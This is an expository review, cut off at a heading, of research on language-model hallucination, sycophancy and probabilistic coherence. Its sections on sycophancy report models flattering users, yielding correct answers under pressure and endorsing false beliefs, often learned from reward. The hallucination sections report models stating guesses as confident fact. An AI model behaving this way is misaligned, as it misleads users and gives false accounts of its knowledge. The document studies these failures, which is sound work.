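Researchers can also detect doubt from the outside. One method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely they spread:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Three attempts that yield three different birthdays have an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1, and ten identical answers have an entropy of 0. The method detects invented answers well because they vary from one attempt to the next, but it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

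So a chatbot may state a date as fact while the network gives that date hardly more probability than any other. This isn't obviously irrational. Someone with no evidence about a birthday *should* spread her credence over the whole year, as the network roughly does. The fault is in the assertion, which conveys more confidence than the probabilities support. A person who did this knowingly would be bluffing, and most people would sooner call her dishonest than irrational.

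Müller and colleagues had 193 people provoke hallucinations with their own prompts and then rate the chatbots from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for avoiding misleading presentation. Nobody checked the answers, so these ratings are only impressions, but they suggest that false confidence bothers people more than error does.

The charge of irrationality is harder to dismiss when a model treats its own guess as fact. Once it has guessed that a man was born on 3 July, it may go on to work out his age and star sign as though it had learned the date from somewhere. Kalai and colleagues list this "snowballing" among the known causes of hallucination. Treating one's own guess as evidence is an epistemic mistake, even if one's credences were sensible beforehand.

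The other is the instruction in the prompt. A clever exam candidate guesses when wrong answers carry no penalty and stops when the examiner announces one. The AA-Omniscience prompt for every model includes the instruction that it is better to abstain than to be wrong, and GPT-5 still got about half the questions wrong. Perhaps it couldn't use information about its own uncertainty. A researcher may be able to read uncertainty from a network's activations even when the network can't use it. Or perhaps GPT-5 could use that information but didn't adjust. Either way, it looks less like a shrewd test-taker maximising its score than like a system with a habit that used to earn points. The prompt doesn't state the size of the penalty, so some of those errors may come from honest overconfidence, but that would hardly show that the model is rational.

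### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable for any language model, however it is trained and graded. One of their proofs uses a technique called diagonalisation. They list every possible model and every possible question, then define the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on down the list. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

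The proof is valid, but it constructs an artificial "truth" from the models' answers so that every model fails. Real facts, such as birthdays and capital cities, don't depend on what language models say about them. The proof also defines any mismatch with the constructed truth as a hallucination, so a model that replies "I don't know" counts as hallucinating whenever the constructed answer is something else.

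Another of their theorems concerns a real problem, deciding whether a program will eventually stop on a given input. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. If a language model answered "yes" or "no" each time and made only finitely many mistakes, one could correct them with a table and have a program that solves the problem. Since that is impossible, the model must make infinitely many mistakes.

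This holds only if the model has to answer "yes" or "no". A cautious program could run the code for a while, answer "yes" if the code stops, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would leave many questions unanswered but never give a false answer. Kalai and colleagues make the general point with a simpler model, which combines a fixed list of questions and answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates. The impossibility results show only that no model can answer everything.

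Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a network of finite size can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, so it has to compress them, and compression introduces errors. This is true in general but doesn't explain the invented birthdays. A date takes about 8.5 bits to store, so the birthdays of eight billion people would fit into about 8.5 gigabytes, far less than the weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up. The model had enough space but lacked the information, and even a model short of space could decline to answer.

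Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on a more serious limit, the trade-off between validity and breadth. For many kinds of language, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. Their own theorem similarly implies that a model can avoid errors if it gives up some of the variety of human writing, for example by answering "I don't know". This seems a small loss for a chatbot that answers factual questions, but it would be a larger one for a chatbot that helps novelists write.

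### Flawed data and other causes

The usual explanation for false answers is that the training text contains many falsehoods. Mohsin and colleagues list errors, outdated facts, conflicting sources and thin coverage of rare subjects among its problems. Kalai and colleagues show that models would make errors even if the training text were perfect, and they expect real text to lead to more.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest repeating a question to help tell whether a wrong answer comes from a popular myth or a gap in the training data. A myth should produce the same wrong answer each time, while a gap should produce varying ones. Models give both kinds of wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that post-training has reduced the repetition of common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Correcting a popular myth is much easier than anticipating every gap, which may be why invented answers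 now seem harder to fix.

Developers also want things other than truth. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that the makers of these systems optimise for speed, helpfulness, user satisfaction and finishing the task, and that the results are "plausibility engines". On his account, benchmarks are only part of the problem. A company whose customers dislike hearing "I don't know" has a reason to train it away even if every scoreboard rewards it. (Raters' preference for agreement is a related pressure, which the next section covers.)

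The theory also has gaps. It sorts every response into correct, incorrect or "I don't know", and counts an answer with a single falsehood as incorrect. If a biography makes 20 independent claims and each is 98% likely to be true, it has about a 33% chance of being counted as incorrect, though most readers would find it useful. The theory also doesn't cover ambiguous questions, or the many ways of hedging that fall short of refusal. For example, a chatbot asked for Kalai's birthday could have correctly answered "sometime in autumn". Most of the other simplifications, such as assuming the training text is perfect, make the predicted error rate too low, so they don't threaten the result about pretraining. The explanation of post-training is less secure. Its central arithmetic is sound, but whether benchmarks are what keeps models guessing is an empirical question.

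### Whether different grading helps

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in the instructions and score answers accordingly. They don't think another specialised test of hallucination will help much, because hundreds of ordinary tests would still reward guessing. If the threshold were stated, a model could do well at any threshold by answering only when its confidence was high enough. Without a stated threshold, developers have to choose between a bold model and a cautious one, and no single choice is best for every test.

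Scoreboards have moved some way in this direction. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave AA-Omniscience a weight of 15% in its Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. If the second part is 1 minus the hallucination rate, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50% would gain from an extra guess only if it was at least 77% confident. But this penalty applies to a small part of the index. FrontierCode 2.0, which has the same weight, grades a model on whether a software project's maintainer would merge its code, so an honest admission of failure presumably gets no credit.

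Some reforms look stricter than they are because they penalize hallucination without giving models a reason to abstain. Artificial Analysis' version of a benchmark for legal work gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This discourages padding a document with invented cases, but a model that hands in nothing also gets no credit.

*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's leading model fell from 92% to 51% in one generation, while accuracy rose by four points. Together with the SimpleQA comparison, this shows that developers can greatly reduce guessing while losing few or no correct answers. These results don't show that new grading caused the reduction, because the models differed in many other ways.

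Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on much the same benchmarks, yet Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% and the leading models of the other two companies have rates of over 50%. Shared incentives can't explain a difference that large, which is a problem for a theory that attributes hallucination to shared benchmarks. The companies must be training their models differently, whether on purpose or not. A developer could test how much the reward matters by training two copies of one model, penalising wrong answers in only one, and then testing both on questions that neither had seen. If Kalai and colleagues are right, the copy trained without the penalty should keep inventing birthdays even when its own probabilities show that it is guessing.

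## Whether sycophancy is faulty reasoning or a response to reward

When a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney and a chatbot abandons Canberra, it may have treated the objection as stronger evidence than it was, which is a failure of epistemic rationality. Or training may have rewarded it for agreeing with users, whatever the facts. In that case, like a flatterer, it may reason well but not say what the evidence supports.

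The two explanations make different predictions. If the model has learned to seek approval, it should defer to the user more than to other people, and most of all to a user who hates being contradicted. If it misjudges evidence, a stranger's opinion should sway it about as much as the user's, and an expert's should sway it more.

### What raters and reward models prefer

The classic case for reward comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants of the time, including Claude 1.3, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and measured four kinds of sycophancy:

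- Feedback: the assistants praised an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- Answers: they shifted towards a user's suggestion even when the user was unsure of it. A wrong suggestion reduced Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.
- Giving way: they dropped correct answers when the user doubted them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
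- Mimicry: they repeated the user's errors. An assistant that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" credited it to Sylvia Plath if the user did.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in human judgments that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but the raters also favoured truthful responses.

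The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar mixture of preferences. Across 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a plain correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic responses, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts and the plain corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic responses, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who couldn't look anything up, also usually preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

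Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues found that feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when they had an earlier model write up to 32 responses and used the reward model to pick the best, mimicry and sycophantic answers became less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

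### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company acknowledged that trying to make a model supportive can have unintended side effects.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". One reward had been restraining the behaviour and another probably encouraged it, so the episode doesn't show that all reward training makes models sycophantic.

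Testing before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but the company went ahead because the users had responded well. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's hidden instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

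This is good evidence that immediate approval can be a poor guide to quality. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in particular, because OpenAI had also changed how the model handled memory and recent information, and called its diagnosis an early assessment.

### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(β × reward) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly training pursues reward rather than staying close to the original model. If all agreeing responses earn one reward and all corrections earn another, then

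new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting))

Suppose raters prefer agreement to correction in 55% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives agreement a score about 0.2 points higher. The table follows a model that initially agrees with a false belief 20% of the time.

| β | If 55% of verdicts favour agreement | If 55% favour correction |
|---|---|---|
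| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | Under 1% |

A bias toward agreement that would be hard to notice in any one rater can turn a model that usually corrects users into one that nearly always agrees with them. The same process removes sycophancy if raters slightly favor correction instead. The result also depends on how often the model agrees at the start. A model that initially agrees in one of every 1,000 answers would agree in only about three of every 1,000 at β = 5.

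Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score sycophantic responses above corrections. They used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and for each they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled more responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others. Reward can therefore account for a good deal of sycophancy, although corrections had the higher average score on most of these questions.

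This can happen even when raters don't enjoy flattery, because some may share the user's misconception and reward what they take to be the truth. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, but it also weakens the general case against human raters. The researchers, most of them at Meta, examined three collections of human preference judgments and used a language model to judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

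| Type of claim | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, which Sharma and colleagues also used, raters favoured agreement more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern. Its voters judge replies to their own prompts, so the result fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions. But the three collections also differ in many other ways.

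A model could learn sycophancy even from sensible verdicts. If most users in the data are right, agreeing with them usually deserves a reward, and the model may learn to agree in general rather than only with true claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the data to test it.

The researchers tested what happens when a language model replaces the human rater. They asked Claude Opus to write marking schemes for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After training on such schemes, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% after training on schemes that favoured the opposite values. The gap was small but appeared for all 20 values. However,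 the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, and results for 20 random values were mixed.

### How much an objection should count

The other explanation needs a standard for how much a model should change its confidence when a user objects. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 80% sure of one of them. The user objects, and users are 1.5 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. By Bayes' rule, the model's odds of being right should fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, which lowers its confidence from 80% to 73%. It should keep its answer and sound a little less certain. It should switch only if users are more than 4 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one.

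A user who only repeats the objection adds almost no new evidence. If the model treated each repetition as a new objection, its confidence would fall to 64%, then 54%, then 44%, and it would switch its answer at the fourth objection. That would be a reasoning error even if the user's approval had no influence on the model.

In practice nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a particular user's objection. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, avoid this problem by comparing the effect of the user's opinion with the effect of a stranger's. They asked models for probabilities in three kinds of uncertain case: how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would find it acceptable. One version of each prompt contained no opinion. In another, a person with a common first name believed that the outcome would occur. In a third, the user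 held this belief ("I believe"). They counted any shift towards the user's opinion beyond the shift caused by the stranger's as sycophancy.

The researchers measured these shifts in log odds. The table converts them to multipliers on the odds, assuming natural logarithms. A multiplier of 1.5 corresponds to the objection in the example above.

| Model | Effect of a stranger's opinion on the odds | Extra effect if the opinion is the user's |
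|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | × 0.96 | × 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | × 0.92 | × 1.87 |
| Mistral 7B | × 1.30 | × 1.42 |
| Phi-4 14B | × 1.20 | × 1.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | × 1.38 | × 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | × 1.09 | × 1.07 |

The user's opinion affected every model more than a stranger's did. Misjudging evidence wouldn't by itself predict that difference, unless users tend to be better informed than strangers. The size of the difference varied greatly between models. The smallest Llama's answers shifted heavily toward the user's opinion but not toward the stranger's. GPT-4o mini's answers shifted by similar amounts for both, so most of its shift looks like an ordinary response to someone's opinion.

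Atwell and colleagues also asked whether this made the models less rational. They had each model estimate how likely the outcome was to begin with, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should have reached from its own estimates. The user's opinion increased the error when the model had already overshot that probability, and usually reduced it when the model had fallen short.

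This result follows mostly from arithmetic. If Bayes' rule gives 60% and a model has answered 70%, a push to 80% must double its error, while the same 10-point push would correct a model that had answered 50%. The calculation also gives the user's opinion no weight, so a reasonable response to a well-informed user can count as an error. The comparison with the stranger is therefore the more useful part of the study.

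To correct the smallest Llama, the researchers trained it on its own most consistent estimates. This reduced the user's extra effect from a factor of 3.2 to 1.13, but the stranger's opinion, which previously had no effect, now multiplied the odds by 1.93. The model therefore weighted the two opinions more equally but was not much harder to sway.

### Stubbornness and criticism

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, removed the user's opinion. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then received advice that the prompt attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could choose whether it agreed or disagreed with Gemma.

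If a model is told how accurate an adviser is, the likelihood ratio is fixed. For an adviser who is right 70% of the time on a question with two answers, it is 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3. The model should multiply its odds by this number if the adviser agrees and divide them by it if the adviser disagrees, so a model that is 80% sure should become 90% sure or 63% sure. Gemma, GPT-4o and o1-preview instead gave opposing advice far more weight than supporting advice.

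The models could also stick to their first answers. When asked to choose again, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time if the prompt hid its first answer, but only 13.1% of the time if the prompt showed it. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was supportive or missing. But a visible answer is hardly independent evidence, since the same model had just produced it.

A simple tendency to please the user would not explain why the models kept answers for one poor reason and gave them up for another, since the user expressed no opinion in either case. However, the advice came in a user's message that also told the model it could change its answer. A model trained to take hints might treat that as a sign that the user wanted a different answer.

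### Sycophancy as a form of updating

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) studied these questions in four newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. (Itai Shapira also led the work on amplification.) They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer, varying only the source of the claim.

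The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. They also followed it more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to side with the source, often by a large margin. One would expect this of a system that treats claims as evidence. But an unsupported claim had slightly more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, as in BASIL.

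In another test, some prompts told the model that the user would see its answer, and others that only an independent grader would. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect in both cases. This counts against the idea that models calculate how to please whoever is reading. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that reward originally caused the behaviour. If training has rewarded deference often enough, a model may defer out of habit, even when the user won't see its answer.

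In practice, models that resist users also tend to resist evidence. Shapira and colleagues gave models suggestions, half of them right and half wrong. Opus 5 adopted 21% of them when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a reliable source. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. Opus 5 therefore accepted at most 54% of the reliable source's correct suggestions, even though its initial answers to those questions were all wrong. Warning a model against sycophancy also made it less responsive to reliable sources.

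To look for a shared mechanism, the researchers studied two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They set to zero the 1,000 weights in each model (about one in every ten million) that contributed most to sycophantic answers, excluding weights that were important for ordinary tasks. The models became less sycophantic, even on new questions and with new kinds of pressure, and performed almost as well as before on reading, factual recall and programming. But they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

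When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the original search. Repeating the original search with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two mechanisms seem to share parts without being identical.

### Can both explanations be right?

Models may have learned from reward to give users' claims too much weight. That would explain the habit's origin, but the habit would still be a failure of epistemic rationality. A model that drops an answer it was 80% sure of because of an objection with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 has misjudged the evidence.

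That verdict assumes that the model's answer expresses its estimate. Some results from Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that it doesn't always. Across 14 models, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% when users signalled that they weren't open to disagreement and 14.0% when they were highly open to it. A user's unwillingness to hear disagreement isn't evidence that their claim is true. However, the two groups of users sent different messages, and the grader considered openness when deciding whether agreement was appropriate, so the comparison is only suggestive.

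Adding a paragraph about the user had a similar effect. A profile that matched the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of seven percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Another person's profile made little difference. Some profiles might contain relevant information, such as a profession, but it is hard to see why knowing more about people would so consistently make their mistaken claims more credible.

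### A common cause with hallucination?

Sycophancy and hallucination could both come from a tendency to give people the kind of answer they seem to want. Xu and colleagues showed that the two can have the same mathematical form. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a connection between them inside six open models.

Researchers sampled ten answers to each trivia question in a large set, and for each model they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activity of fewer than 0.1% of the model's neurons, the basic units of the network. In Gemma 3 27B, the classifier recognised false answers to new trivia questions with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for one that used the same number of random neurons. It also worked on questions about invented things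 in most models, but in Llama 3.1 8B it did worse on these than the classifier that used random neurons.

Next, the researchers multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Turning the neurons up generally made models more likely to accept false premises, believe misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues call this tendency over-compliance. The same neurons predicted hallucinations in the base models, and instruction tuning had changed them little. That fits evidence that some sycophancy arises before reinforcement learning, although in the base models the researchers tested only whether the neurons predicted hallucination.

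The experiment shows that some components contribute to both problems, but not that the problems have a single cause. The effects were uneven, and in the smallest Gemma model, sycophancy rose and then fell as the researchers amplified the neurons. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that strong interference may push a network into states it doesn't normally reach. A shared readiness to comply could make both errors more likely, but inventing a birthday also requires a gap in the model's knowledge, whereas a model that abandons Canberra as its answer was right a moment earlier.

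### How common sycophancy is

Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on what researchers count. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite Fanous and colleagues, who found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions in 2025, though a model changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that models from seven families agreed with a user's incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average.

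Bhattacharjee and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison, and they counted agreement as sycophancy only where the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. When the 14 models had no profile or earlier conversation to draw on, their rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. They included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Claude models, some of which had rates close to zero. The researchers wrote the messages to provoke sycophancy, so ordinary users may well see less of it.

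The rates at which Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 adopted suggestions, 21% and 78%, include correct suggestions, so they are not sycophancy rates. But to reach 78%, Sonnet 5 must have adopted at least 56% of the wrong ones. Since models from one developer can differ this much, and some models show almost no sycophancy on Meta's test, sycophancy can't be an unavoidable result of training on human feedback. A low sycophancy rate is good only if the model still accepts corrections, which Meta's test doesn't measure.

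### Whether it is one thing

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours. Factual sycophancy is endorsing a false claim, feedback sycophancy is overpraising a user's work, and social sycophancy is giving too much support to a user's personal judgements or moral views. The evidence so far suggests that these are separate behaviours. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad experimented on model weights and found no consistent sign that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with the feedback or social kinds. Sharma and colleagues had earlier tracked three of their own four kinds of sycophancy during optimisation and found that some increased while others decreased.

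Faulty reasoning and reward probably don't explain every case of sycophancy equally well. A user's objection to an answer about Australia's capital is evidence about the answer, so a model can go wrong by giving it too much weight. A user's fondness for her own poem is much weaker evidence of its quality, and a model could overpraise the poem while still judging it accurately. Reward seems the more natural explanation for that overpraise, and for the GPT-4o update, whose worst effects were on how users felt and what they decided to do.

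A chatbot can also favour a user's belief without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths consider a perfectly Bayesian user who tells a chatbot her hypothesis and receives examples chosen to fit it. If she mistakes these examples for a fair sample of the world, she reasons correctly from them and becomes steadily more confident, but gets no closer to the truth.

In one experiment, 557 people saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules, whereas 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess is wrong. When an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot supplied further examples, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the examples were random sequences of even numbers. Most people in the random group failed too, but their average confidence fell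 by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale, while in the GPT-5.1 group it rose by 5.4.

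## Whether a model's answers and probabilities contradict one another

Sycophancy can be hard to spot in a single reply. If a chatbot tells one user that a policy is sensible and another that it is foolish, each answer may look reasonable until someone compares them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures of language models show up only when answers are compared. They blame the usual practice of scoring one answer at a time, which does not penalise contradictions between answers.

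### Kinds of inconsistency

The table lists six kinds of inconsistency, some of which are weak evidence of bad reasoning. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) collected the forecasts for *From Prompts to Posteriors* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro about future events in separate chats. The examples about drinks and the umbrella are invented.

| Inconsistency | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
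| Different answers on repeated runs | Three birthdays for one man | Sampling |
| Different answers to a reworded question | 3% for "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, 10% for a death toll in "four figures" | Sampling, or a real difference in meaning |
| Contradictory statements | Switching doors makes no difference, and contestants who switch will win | Sampling, if the statements come from separate chats |
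| Probabilities that don't fit together | 50% that a Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election, 55% that someone else does | Sampling, if each number comes from a single run |
| Preferences that run in a circle | Tea over coffee, coffee over juice, juice over tea | Sampling, if the options are about equally good |
| Words that don't match deeds | A 90% chance of rain, but no umbrella | A goal the observer doesn't know about |

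Sampling accounts for the three birthdays, but it is a weak explanation for Llama 2's answer about switching doors, because the first statement was already part of the input when the model wrote the second.

Researchers can separate random variation from systematic inconsistency by repeating each question and averaging the answers. If a model's answers average 50% for a Democrat winning an election and 55% for anyone else winning, they total 105%, and more runs won't remove the extra five points. Small differences between runs matter much less. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an election model that puts a candidate's chance of winning at 48% with one random seed and 50% with another, which is no reason to discard the model.

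*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites Yamin and colleagues' finding that the probabilities models state don't fully explain the decisions they make. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single inferred number predicts a capable model's answers well, though not perfectly.

### Dutch books

An exact test of whether probabilities contradict one another is whether someone who bets according to them can be sold a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.4 should regard 40 cents as a fair price to buy or sell it. If she also regards 70 cents as fair for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry, a bookmaker can sell her both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses 10 cents whether or not it rains.

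The mathematician Bruno de Finetti published the central result in 1937. Take any finite list of events whose logical relations are known, and a stated probability for each. De Finetti's theorem says that these two conditions always hold or fail together:

- Some single probability distribution could produce all the stated probabilities.
- No set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

The first condition is the definition of coherence. The second is useful for testing because a researcher can check it without knowing which events will happen. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits the proof that coherent probabilities are safe from such bets to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who found it independently in 1955.)

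*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) used the theorem to measure how incoherent language models are. In one example, a model estimated how a stock would move on the next trading day. Here, z is the day's return divided by the standard deviation of the stock's recent daily returns. The table adds a bookmaker who trades $100 tickets at the model's prices.

| Event | Stated probability | Bookmaker's trade |
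|---|---|---|
| z from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buys for $40.00 |
| z from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buys for $38.33 |
| z from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sells for $81.67 |

The wide range consists of the two narrow ones, which don't overlap, so its probability should be the sum of theirs, 0.7833. The bookmaker takes in $3.34 more than he spends. If z lands between −1 and 1, one of his two tickets pays the $100 he owes on the ticket he sold. Otherwise no ticket pays, so he keeps the $3.34 either way. The stakes add up to $300, so his sure profit is $0.0111 per dollar staked.

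Andrews and Sarkar's measure is the largest sure profit that anyone could make from a model's answers:

incoherence = max over bets of (min over outcomes of Σ b × (X − p)), where Σ |b| ≤ 1

Here p is the stated probability of an event, X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the stake, which is negative when the bookmaker sells. Linear programming finds the best bets. The result is also the smallest number d for which changing each probability by at most d can make the whole set coherent. In the example, the probabilities become coherent if the first two rise by 0.0111 and the third falls by 0.0111.

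### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading days in late 2025 and two stocks for each, giving 100 "stock-days". Each prompt showed the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. The next day's z could fall into one of four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, or above 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session and asked for answers to four decimal places. They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, most of them from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

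GPT-OSS-120B was also the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average profit of 0.002 per dollar staked. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of that. The profit was under 0.001 on about half of the stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.199, about a hundred times as much. The profit would be 0.2 if a model gave both an event and its opposite a probability of 70%, and 0.002 if it gave both 50.2%.

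The models differed little in accuracy, with average Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216 (lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25). The range is narrow largely because nobody can predict much about tomorrow's return. If returns followed a standard bell curve, even a forecaster who knew the curve exactly would average about 0.205. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). Some of the newer models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could distort their accuracy scores but wouldn't by itself make their forecasts incoherent.

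The rest of the experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, the average profit rose by 0.0024. Extra questions can never lower this profit, since a bookmaker can ignore any ticket he doesn't want, so they also compared sets of eight questions each. In the linked sets, four questions covered the cases where stock A falls sharply and stock B lands in the first, second, third or fourth range. Those four probabilities have to add up to the probability that stock A falls sharply. The questions in the other sets were more loosely connected. The linked sets were more incoherent by about 0.001, and by 0.002 in a similar comparison across two days.

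Adding irrelevant remarks to the prompts, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", had a larger effect, in some cases raising incoherence about tenfold. In one of the most harmful remarks, the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%. This effect is probably due to anchoring. The same remark accompanied every question, so a model that moves towards 70% for both an event and its opposite will end up with a total above 100%. A remark expressing optimism about the stock was similarly harmful. A coherent forecaster might take the optimism as evidence that the stock would rise, but she would then lower the probability that it would fall by as much as she raised the probability that it wouldn't.

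Relevant information didn't reliably help either. The forecasts became more coherent when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen into each range, but much less coherent when the model was told to count those frequencies itself, perhaps because it had to count afresh in every session and didn't always get the same totals. Adding a news headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent.

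### Forecasts of world events

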